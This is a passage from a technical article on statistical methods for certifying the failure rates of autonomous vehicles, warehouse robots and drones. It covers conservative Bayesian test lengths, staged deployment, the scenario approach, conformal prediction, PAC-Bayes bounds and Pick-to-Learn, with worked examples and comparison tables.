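Here $\varepsilon$ is the engineering goal, which is stricter than the limit $p$ that the test must support. Infinitely many priors satisfy this condition. The method finds the prior with the lowest posterior confidence in $p$, so the result is safe for anyone who accepts $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever else they believe.

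For a test without failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, because any lower rate would make a clean test more likely and so earn more credit from it. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. A rate between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would satisfy the claim, and a rate far above $p$ would probably have shown itself in the test. The posterior confidence is then

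$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n},$$

and solving for the length of the test gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{C\,(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}.$$

In the driving example of Zhao and colleagues, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer aims for a car 100 times safer. If the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the developer has reached that goal, the logarithm is $\ln(19/9) = 0.75$ and the car must drive 69 million miles without a death. With 10% prior confidence, it must drive 476 million. The table gives some other values and the chance that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass each test.

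| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death | Chance that a car at the human death rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

As the last column shows, a drive of 69 million miles is a weak test, because a car at the human death rate would pass it almost half the time. Most of the 95% confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the drive. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no driving, and lowering $\theta$ from 90% to 80% doubles the distance required.

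The goal itself affects the distance much less. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is only ten times safer than human drivers, the requirement rises from 69 to 76 million miles. It therefore makes sense to choose a modest goal and defend it well, because 90% confidence is easier to justify for a tenfold improvement than for a hundredfold one. Prior confidence also shortens the warehouse robot's test. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the robot touches someone at most once in a million missions, it needs 83,000 clean missions to support a limit of one in 100,000. That takes one robot about 17 months, compared with five years for the classical test.

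No amount of clean driving can support a limit stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is spread below that value. Assessors who can justify more detailed beliefs may add them. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the conservative results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the prior is specified more completely.

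A prior that is pessimistic for one measure can be optimistic for another, so each measure needs its own proof. Before any driving, the two-point prior with $\theta = 0.9$ gives an expected rate of about 1.2 deaths per billion miles, because it places the 10% of doubt just above the human rate. But the assessor has not ruled out a rate of one death per mile, and putting the 10% there instead raises the expected rate to one death in ten miles. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one measure to calculate another gives results that err towards optimism.

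The method also assumes that test runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 extension of the method, lets the assessor doubt this assumption. If the assessor does doubt it and the prior evidence is also weak, confidence can eventually fall as runs without failures accumulate, because a mediocre system whose successes come in streaks could also produce a very long streak.

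### What one death does to the requirement

With $k$ deaths, the worst prior still has two points, but their positions change. Let $x_1$ be the point at or below $\varepsilon$ and $x_3$ the point above $p$. With the likelihood $L$ defined above, the posterior confidence becomes

$$C = \frac{\theta L(x_1)}{\theta L(x_1)+(1-\theta)L(x_3)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues also need a lower limit on $x_1$, the lowest death rate any car could have. They set it at $10^{-15}$ per mile because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

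With 90% prior confidence, showing that a car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes 69 million miles if there are no deaths and about 1.56 billion if there is one. A company whose car kills someone just after driving 69 million miles without a death would therefore have to drive another 1.5 billion to restore its claim. The classical test with one permitted death requires 435 million miles.

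The increase is so large because the worst prior now assumes that the good cars are almost perfect, whereas after a clean test it assumed that they only just met the goal. A car that kills once in $10^{15}$ miles would practically never have caused the death, so the death counts heavily against the whole 90%. The result therefore depends on the best possible death rate, which nobody can measure. If that rate were $10^{-12}$ per mile instead of $10^{-15}$, the requirement would be about 920 million miles, and if all the good cars exactly met the goal, it would be about 500 million. An assessor who wants to use the method after a death should say more about how good the good cars could plausibly be.

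With 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles, while the standard priors require about 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference on public safety grounds. But 43 deaths provide enough data for two quite different priors to give similar results, so most of the twelvefold difference probably comes from how crudely the method describes the prior. The method is most useful when there are no failures. It also needs sufficiently detailed failure records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that coarse failure logs can make even conservative claims too optimistic.

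### Keeping the evidence after an update or a move

Developers would like to count miles driven with one software version as evidence for the next, or miles driven in one city as evidence for another. Industry has long accepted informal arguments for doing this, under names such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) set out to give these arguments a statistical basis in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*.

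Zhao and colleagues treat the old and new failure rates as two unknowns, $X$ and $Y$. The assessor keeps the prior confidence $\theta$ in the old version and adds a second number, $\varphi$, the probability that the new version is no worse:

$$\Pr(Y \le X) = \varphi.$$

The old version has driven $n_A$ miles without a death and the new one $n_B$. If $\varphi > 1-\theta$ and $p_l$ is the best possible rate, the lowest posterior confidence in the new version is

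$$\frac{G}{G + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}, \qquad G = (\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}.$$

$G$ stands for the case in which both versions meet the goal. In the next term, both are just worse than the limit, and miles driven by either one make this case less likely. In the last term, the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just worse than the limit, so only miles driven by the new version can make this case less likely.

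Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles, which was enough to approve it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, then $\varphi = 1$, the last term disappears and no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80%, Zhao and colleagues read a requirement of about 170 million from a graph, while solving the formula gives 177 million.

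The last figure is more than twice the miles that the old version needed starting from zero miles, even though the new version is probably at least as safe, because the assessor starts with different evidence about each. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but knows the new version only by comparison with the old one. That comparison leaves a 20% chance that the new version is worse, with no limit on how much worse. If design reviews and simulations of the new version justify 90% confidence in it directly, 69 million new miles are enough and the old ones can be left out. By the formula, the comparison requires fewer miles than this direct approach only if $\varphi$ is above about 95%.

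More driving by the old version reduces the new miles required only up to a point. At $\varphi = 0.99$, about 93 million old miles would remove the need for new ones. At $\varphi = 0.80$, the requirement never falls below about 160 million new miles, and it eventually rises as the old version drives further. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces this to the last term of the formula. As the old version accumulates clean miles, it looks closer to perfect, and the cases that remain plausible include some in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not.

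They found that the effect disappears if the new version is no worse with probability $\varphi$ whatever the old version's true failure rate is, a stronger assumption they call unconditional improvement. An example is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged car. Barring a design error, the improved car can fail only in situations where the old one would also fail. Confidence in the new version then rises steadily with the old version's miles, and in the limit the failure-free formula applies to the new version with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$. With $\varphi = 0.99$, this would give 99% confidence in the new version before it had driven a mile.

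A retrained network fits this description less easily. It may handle a thousand new scenes correctly and fail on one that its predecessor managed, so its failures are not necessarily a subset of the old ones. Zhao and colleagues consider it unsafe to justify a high $\varphi$ from a record of steady improvement, such as a falling rate of disengagements (moments when control passes from a test car to its human driver). Drivers sometimes intervene without need and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. More importantly, a downward trend does not show that every update is an improvement. The latest update may have multiplied the failure rate, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect this until the next failure.

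The case is simpler when the vehicle stays the same and only its operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain combined with darkness, make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving. The researchers took this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assumed, for each season, 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They then tested the claim that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones.

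An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is much better than discarding the winter data and much more cautious than counting it in full. But the rate is specific to those inputs, and the gain levels off as winter scenarios accumulate. Going from "14% against 9%" to "90% confident" also requires judgement, because a car may cope well with rain and badly with the low evening sun of summer. The calculation does not cover software updates, which the three researchers leave to future work.

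### Deploying in stages

All these requirements concern a failure rate that is supposed to hold for as long as the system is in use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, instead consider the probability that nothing goes wrong during only the next period of operation. If that probability is high enough, the operator runs the system for that period, and if nothing goes wrong, the clean record justifies a longer one. They call this confidence bootstrapping.

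In its simplest version, the assessor states a prior confidence $P_0$ that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, so that its failure rate is zero. If there is a fault, the rate is some unknown $q$. After $T$ trips without a mishap, the probability of $kT$ further trips without one is at least

$$\min_q \frac{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{(k+1)T}}{P_0+(1-P_0)(1-q)^{T}}.$$

The worst $q$ is intermediate, because a large one would already have caused a mishap and a small one would be unlikely to cause one soon. Bishop and colleagues call $kT$ the confidence horizon. The table gives the prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap up to that horizon. Its last column gives the horizon in calendar time for a fleet that grows at a constant rate.

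| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed | Calendar time ahead, as a multiple of time elapsed, for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 9 |

An operator with 92% prior confidence in the warehouse robots could run a fixed fleet for two months and then, if nothing has gone wrong, for another ten. For a fleet that grows steadily from nothing, total operation increases with the square of time, so the horizon shrinks from $k$ to $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times the period elapsed. A sudden expansion shortens it more. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years in a restricted environment such as a mine, which gives a horizon of ten years at that scale. When the factory begins to deliver ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Starting with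 three a month and raising production to ten a year later keeps it above 15 months. An operator can therefore use the formula to decide how fast to expand.

Aircraft already enter service somewhat like this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. The tests need to support only the first six months of service with a few aircraft, and experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the multiple at about ten for aviation, starting from 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults.

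It would be unreasonable to have substantial confidence that a car in city traffic has a failure rate of exactly zero, so Bishop and colleagues suggest relying on a small upper bound instead, which works for a short time. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a test car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and will accept a 90% chance of no accident in each stage. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. After these 13 car-months, the fleet can drive for 39 more, which takes nine cars a little over four months. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the bound can be treated as zero for about the first 100 car-months. After that, even the accepted accident rate adds noticeably to the risk.

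A 90% chance of no accident still leaves a 10% chance of one, and the other road users exposed to that risk have not agreed to it. The scheme also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, and a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues consider that loss of confidence reasonable in early operation, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming for a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. But it makes the scheme unsuitable for a large, mature fleet, in which even acceptably safe cars will sometimes crash.

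Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, start from the same circular problem. Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. They illustrate it with a developer who drives 10 million test miles, records 100 million miles of road data and simulates 10 billion miles from that data. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 90% chance of being absent from the road test and a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If the recordings don't include it, the simulation may leave it out too. Many different events this rare may together cause most of the deaths, even though each one adds little to the risk.

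Koopman and Wagner propose permitting deployment when the expected level of safety is acceptable, even if the uncertainty around it includes unacceptable outcomes. In return, the developer must do as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable, follow established engineering standards, and maintain a culture in which people report and correct problems. The developer must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements linked to particular claims in the safety case. These include near misses, so that engineers can find and correct a cause before anyone is hurt. They explicitly reject lowering the initial standard on the promise that later updates will fix the faults.

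Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so monitoring them can reveal a problem much sooner. But the proposal gives no formula or threshold for how many near misses should stop a fleet or how much uncertainty may remain. A developer could reasonably use confidence bootstrapping to set the size of each step and near-miss monitoring to help the operator decide whether to stop before the first accident.

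### Can anyone justify the prior confidence?

The value of $\theta$ may be little more than an opinion. A high value can cut the required driving by three quarters, so a developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to believe in one. Strigini acknowledges that the result depends heavily on $\theta$ and that strong claims remain hard to prove. Bishop and colleagues treat how much confidence good development practice deserves as a separate problem. They also give examples of how wrong experts can be. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

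Part of the reply is that leaving $\theta$ out does not remove the doubt. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a 2025 talk, Strigini imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% turn out to have one in 100. A passenger on a new type, with no other information, faces a risk of

$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3},$$

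or 10,000 times the certified figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% of types for which the certification was wrong. This is awkward for positive trust balance as well, because the expected level of safety can be acceptable only if the chance of a very bad system is tiny. Safe operation reduces the risk quickly at first. After 300 flights without an accident, the probability that the type is a bad one falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the risk on the next flight to about one in 18,000.

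Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) propose estimating the doubt from history, by studying how often similar safety claims later proved wrong. If two of 20 comparable systems turned out less safe than their developers had claimed, an assessor has little basis for a prior confidence much above 90%. Zhao and colleagues also describe basing $\theta$ on such records, then lowering it somewhat to allow for their quality. They expect the strongest support for a high $\theta$ to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Few systems comparable to the learned controller itself have long records, so there is little historical support yet for giving it a high $\theta$.

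Bishop and colleagues also recommend backup arguments, which are weaker claims that would hold even if the main one failed. In the airliner example, suppose separate evidence shows that even the bad types have at most one accident in 10,000 flights. The initial risk then falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000, even though confidence in the main claim hasn't changed. For the warehouse robot, a mechanical speed limit could support such an argument about serious injuries, because it would still work if the vision network performed far worse than it did in tests.

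## Guarantees computed from a sample of recorded runs

Several methods from control engineering and machine learning need no prior confidence. They treat the machine as a black box and use $N$ independent runs to derive a statement of the form "with confidence $1-\beta$, a new run fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$". A run can be a mission of the warehouse robot, a drone flight or an attempt to pick up an object.

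The failure rate $\varepsilon$ applies to future runs of the finished controller, in the same mix of situations as the recorded runs. $\beta$ is the chance that the recorded runs were so untypical that the statement is false. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each record their own runs and calculate a limit on the failure rate with $\beta = 0.05$. Up to about 50 of them will calculate a limit that is lower than their controller's true failure rate, and no laboratory can tell from its own data whether it is one of them.

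Testing a finished controller, with no failures or only a few allowed, already gives a guarantee of this kind. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, call this the test-set approach and note that no run can be used for both training and testing. Most of the methods in this section try to use the same runs for both.

### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi introduced the scenario approach in 2005 for designs that should satisfy a condition in each of infinitely many possible situations. Engineers draw $N$ situations at random and look for the best design that satisfies the condition in all of them. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) explains how well such a design does in situations outside the sample.

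Suppose the warehouse robot uses a formula with ten adjustable coefficients to calculate its braking distance from its speed, load and other measurements. The engineers want the distances to be short so that the robot does not stop needlessly, but in each of $N$ recorded stops, the formula must give at least the distance the robot needed. The ten coefficients are the design variables, so $d = 10$. The problem is convex, which means roughly that if two designs meet the conditions, any blend of them does too.

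For convex problems, the scenario theorem states that if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the draw of the $N$ situations, the best design violates the condition in a new situation with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A simpler formula gives a number of runs that is always sufficient:

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right).$$

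The sum in the theorem also appears in the formula for a test with permitted failures, with $d-1$ in place of the number of failures. Fitting ten coefficients to the data therefore requires as many runs as testing a finished controller with nine failures allowed. This is because at most $d$ of the recorded situations determine the best design, and the engineers could delete the others without changing it. With a single design variable, the theorem reduces to the failure-free test.

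For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and $d = 10$, the simple formula gives $200 \times (13.8+10)$, or about 4,800 stops. Solving the sum directly reduces this to about 3,260. If the limit is one failure in 100 million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$) instead of one in 100, the simple formula gives 4.8 billion stops. At one recorded stop per mission, the fleet of 50 robots would take over 1,600 years to collect them.

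Making $\beta$ very small requires relatively little extra data, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ adds about 2,800 stops to the 4,800. Campi and colleagues therefore recommend values such as $10^{-10}$, which they regard as zero in practice. But $\beta$ accounts only for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative, not for the chance that the sample wasn't random or that someone logged the stops wrongly. Either of those errors is far more likely than one in ten billion.

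In one example, Campi and colleagues design a controller that suppresses noise in a system whose parameters are uncertain. With three design variables, a limit of $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, they need 5,206 versions of the system, which they drew uniformly from a range they had chosen. The resulting controller keeps the variance of the output below 1.16 in at least 99% of possible versions. As they explain, the probabilities in a scenario problem sometimes describe how often situations occur and sometimes only how much importance the designer gives them. If the probabilities describe importance, $\varepsilon$ is not a failure rate in service, and an assessor should not compare it with one.

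*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that $N$ can be too large for the software that solves the optimisation problem. Claims about every state of a machine are harder still. *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2023) uses scenarios to find a certificate function, and notes that the data required generally grows exponentially with the dimension of the system.

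The convexity condition excludes neural networks. Even if the theorem applied to them, a network with ten million weights would need two billion runs for a limit of 1%. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to general decision rules. Engineers using the extended theory count the recorded situations that determined the design, which can be far fewer than the design variables. Pick-to-Learn, described below, builds on this idea.

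### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin around the output of a model that engineers have already trained. Suppose the robot's network predicts where a nearby person will be one second later, and the robot stays clear of that point by some margin. The calibration has four steps:

1. The engineers train the network and freeze it.
2. They record $n$ new encounters with people and give each a score, here the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
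3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. They choose an error rate $\alpha$ and use the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the margin.

The prediction error in the next encounter then exceeds the margin with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, with 99 encounters and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k = 99$, so the margin is the largest of the 99 scores. The next encounter adds a 100th score from the same mix of situations. Each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the margin with probability 1/100.

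The position $k$ cannot be greater than $n$, which gives a minimum sample of

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

This is 99 encounters for an error rate of 1%, 999 for 0.1% and almost 100 million for $10^{-8}$.

Conformal prediction can support a limit of 1% with 99 encounters, while a failure-free test needs about 300 runs to support the same limit at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have recorded. They have only one set, and the margin they get from it has its own true error rate. If the margin is the largest of $n$ scores, that rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 99 encounters, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. The average might be enough for an operator who calibrates thousands of different models,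 but it usually isn't for someone who has to approve a single robot.

Paccagnan and colleagues give a version with a fixed confidence level. The true error rate of the margin is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{j}\,\varepsilon^j(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j} \le \beta.$$

For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, this takes 299 encounters, the same number as the failure-free test. The formula also applies to the robot's person detector. The engineers set its threshold so that 999 out of 1,000 images of people scored above it. The observed error rate is therefore 0.1%, but at 95% confidence the data supports only an upper limit of 0.47%.

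The guaranteed rate is also an average over situations. If a tenth of all encounters happen at the dim end of the hall, the margin could be too small in 10% of those and never anywhere else, and the overall rate would still be 1%.

The argument about ranks fails under distribution shift, because the new score no longer comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose a fraction $q$ of encounters now involves seasonal staff with tall trolleys. The calibration set includes no such encounters, so it cannot reveal the change. In the worst case the margin fails in all of these encounters, and the error rate rises to $(1-q)\alpha+q$, which is about 6% when $\alpha = 1\%$ and $q = 5\%$.

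The new margin can cause a shift too. People may walk differently around a robot that keeps a greater distance, so recordings made with the old margin may no longer represent their behaviour. It is therefore safer to record the calibration runs with a margin close to the final one and to check the error rate again afterwards.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Choosing among 100 candidate controllers by their test records makes the winner's record misleading, but a longer test can correct for this. A candidate whose failure rate is above $\varepsilon$ completes $N$ runs without failure with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The chance that at least one such candidate among the 100 does so is at most $100(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 760 failure-free runs per candidate, compared with about 300 for a single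 controller. The guarantee covers all 100 candidates at once, so the developers may choose any that completes its runs without failure.

Training a neural network means choosing from a practically unlimited number of controllers, so nobody can count the candidates. Generalisation bounds replace the count with a measure of how flexible the whole class of controllers is. The oldest such measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $D$, is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the rule "brake if a person is nearer than $c$ metres", where only $c$ is adjustable, has $D = 1$. For one person, $c$ can be set to give either answer, but for two people at one and two metres, no value makes the robot brake for the far one and ignore the near one.

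If $\hat R$ is the share of failures in the $N$ recorded runs and $R$ is the true failure rate, one standard bound is

$$R \le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eN/D)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

The bound holds with confidence $1-\beta$ for every controller in the class simultaneously. Even for the rule with one adjustable number, 1,000 runs at 95% confidence leave a margin of 16 percentage points. For a large network, $D$ is usually at least on the order of the number of weights. If $D$ is ten million, the limit on the failure rate stays above 100% until about 54 million runs. A limit above 100% is called vacuous because every controller satisfies it. Reducing the first square root to ten percentage points would take about 17 billion runs.

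Rademacher complexity depends on the recorded data as well as on the class. Imagine giving each of the $N$ runs a random sign, plus or minus, and then searching the class for the controller whose failures best match the plus signs. The complexity $\mathcal R_N$ is the average match that this search achieves:

$$\mathcal R_N = \mathbb E\left[\max_h \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)\right], \qquad R \le \hat R+2\mathcal R_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

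Here $\sigma_i$ is the random sign of run $i$, and $\ell(h,z_i)$ is 1 if controller $h$ fails in that run and 0 otherwise. If the class can match any pattern of signs, some controller in it fails in exactly the runs with a plus sign, which is half of them on average. Then $\mathcal R_N = 1/2$, so $2\mathcal R_N = 1$ and the bound is vacuous again.

Both bounds have to hold for every controller in the class, including one that has memorised every recorded run and fails in all others. Training may never produce such a controller, but the bounds are no tighter if it doesn't. For this reason, Paccagnan and colleagues consider them unsuitable for safety-critical control.

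### PAC-Bayes bounds and what they have given for robots

PAC-Bayes bounds (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") do not treat all controllers in the class alike. Before seeing the data, the engineers choose a probability distribution $P$ over controllers. After training they choose another, $Q$, and at the start of each run the robot draws its controller at random from $Q$. In a common version, which holds with confidence $1-\beta$ for every $Q$ at once,

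$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

$L(Q)$ is the expected failure rate in new situations and $\hat L(Q)$ the average in the recorded ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$ and is zero if the two are equal. If $P$ spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 controllers and $Q$ picks out one of them, the divergence is $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the square root comes to 9.5 percentage points. If the chosen controller never failed in those runs, a sharper version of the bound lowers the limit on its expected failure rate from 9.5% to 1.8%. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this version.

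$P$ is called the prior, but unlike the priors in the previous section, it does not express how probable anyone thinks a failure rate is. A badly chosen $P$ makes the bound loose but leaves it valid, whereas an overconfident prior in Bayesian inference can make the conclusion wrong.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied the method to robots that react to camera or depth images. For a small drone flying between obstacles, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee that it would cross at least 88.6% of new environments without a collision. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. For a robot arm with a neural network controller, 2,000 training objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% in grasping new objects.

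These bounds are far from vacuous, which was an advance for controllers with such complicated inputs, but they still allow a collision in more than one environment out of nine. The drone guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The real flights suggest the result carries over to hardware, but 20 trials are too few to confirm a rate of 88.6%.

The method also requires Majumdar and colleagues to know how any candidate controller would have done in each of the 1,000 environments, so they need a simulator, or hardware on which failures do no harm. A log of the old controller's run in an aisle is not enough, because a new controller might have acted differently there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounds computed from runs of a different policy, with more weight given to actions the new policy would also have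 taken, but these bounds need extra correction terms for bias and variance.

Guarantees also average over different things in different applications. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) averages the success rate over new environments and the random choice of policy, while the 99% confidence refers to the draw of the training environments. In *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) consider products from one factory that differ slightly in mass or friction. Their bound limits the expected cost for the average product, so a few badly built ones could do much worse. This cost combines control effort with deviations from the target and has no upper limit, so they need a constant that allows for the worst possible growth of the deviations. They admit that this constant can be conservative. They also run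 every candidate controller $n$ times, so choosing among 100 controllers takes $100n$ runs.

PAC-Bayes bounds are loose mainly because of the distance between $Q$ and $P$. Tasdighi and colleagues reduce this distance by splitting the data into portions and using each portion to choose the prior for the next. For simulated walking and running tasks, they report certificates that they consider tight enough for practical use. But data used to choose a prior cannot also count in the bound that uses that prior, so some of the trade-off between training data and test data returns.

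### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn lets engineers use any training algorithm and still certify the resulting controller with the same data they trained it on. They need an initial controller, $N$ recorded situations that they can replay with a new controller, and a way to rank failures by severity. The initial controller may come from separate data, such as an earlier simulation.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 recorded situations from the warehouse. They replay all of them with the initial controller and find the one in which the robot hits someone hardest. They add this situation to the training set, retrain, and replay the remaining 999. If there are still collisions, they add the worst and train again. They stop when the controller handles every situation outside the training set.

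If this takes ten rounds, the training set contains ten situations, and anyone who had only those ten could rebuild the final controller exactly. In this sense the procedure has compressed 1,000 situations into ten. The other 990 resemble a failure-free test. A genuine test of 990 runs would support a limit of 0.46% at 99% confidence, but these runs are not a genuine test, because the engineers looked at them in every round and stopped only when no failure was left. The bound has to allow for the many different sets of ten that they could have ended up with. If $k$ is the size of the training set, the limit $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

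$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}.$$

For 1,000 situations and 99% confidence, the limit is 0.65% if the initial controller needs no training, 2.5% if it is trained on ten selected situations, and 13.7% if it is trained on 100. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a network with ten million weights can get a useful limit as long as it learns the task from a few well-chosen situations.

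The proof relies on a property called preference, which means that the procedure would still have selected the same ten situations if the engineers had never recorded some of the 990 unused ones. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, proved that the limit cannot be improved without additional assumptions about the controller or the data. They constructed a case in which it fails with a probability as close to $\beta$ as one likes.

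Engineers can also certify a property they ignored during training, without new runs. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to do this for scenario designs, and an extended version of Pick-to-Learn works similarly. Suppose the robot has learned not to touch anyone, and the assessor now asks how often it comes within 30 centimetres of a person. If this happens in five of the 990 unused situations, $k$ rises from 10 to 15 and the limit rises from 2.5% to 3.2%.

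Paccagnan and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated drone that had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden zones. They used 50 recorded sequences of gusts, each 64 time steps long. At 99.2% confidence, Pick-to-Learn certified a success rate above 64% on average. The established method, which first builds a set of models that contains the true system with high confidence, certified 38%.

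They also compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes on a simple linear system, using 128 recorded runs. The average upper limit on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold was 29.4% with Pick-to-Learn and 35.3% with PAC-Bayes. The true probabilities were 16.4% and 17.9% respectively, so both limits were nearly twice the real value. In a third experiment, they used 2,000 simulated end states of an oscillator to find a region that should contain future end states. Pick-to-Learn certified that at most 3.4% would fall outside its region, which was more than 10% smaller than the one from conformal prediction with a comparable guarantee.

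All three comparisons are with methods limited to the same small data set. If the drone's developers could train it on other data first, they could save the 50 gust sequences for an ordinary test. If the drone had no failures, that test would certify a success rate of 91% at the same confidence. Pick-to-Learn is most useful when situations are expensive to record and there is no good substitute for them in training. A developer with a realistic simulator and few real runs will often do better to train in the simulator and keep the real runs for the test.

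### How the methods compare for rare failures

The table gives the number of runs each method needs for a frequent and a rare failure. All rows use $\beta = 10^{-6}$ except conformal prediction, which has no confidence level in its average form.

| Method | At most 1 failure in 100 runs | At most 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free test of a finished controller | 1,375 | 1.4 billion |
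| PAC-Bayes, one controller chosen from 10,000, no failures | 2,750 | 3.5 billion |
| Scenario approach with 10 design variables | 3,260 | 3.3 billion |
| Pick-to-Learn with 10 selected situations | 3,890 | 3.9 billion |
| Conformal prediction, average guarantee | 99 | 100 million |

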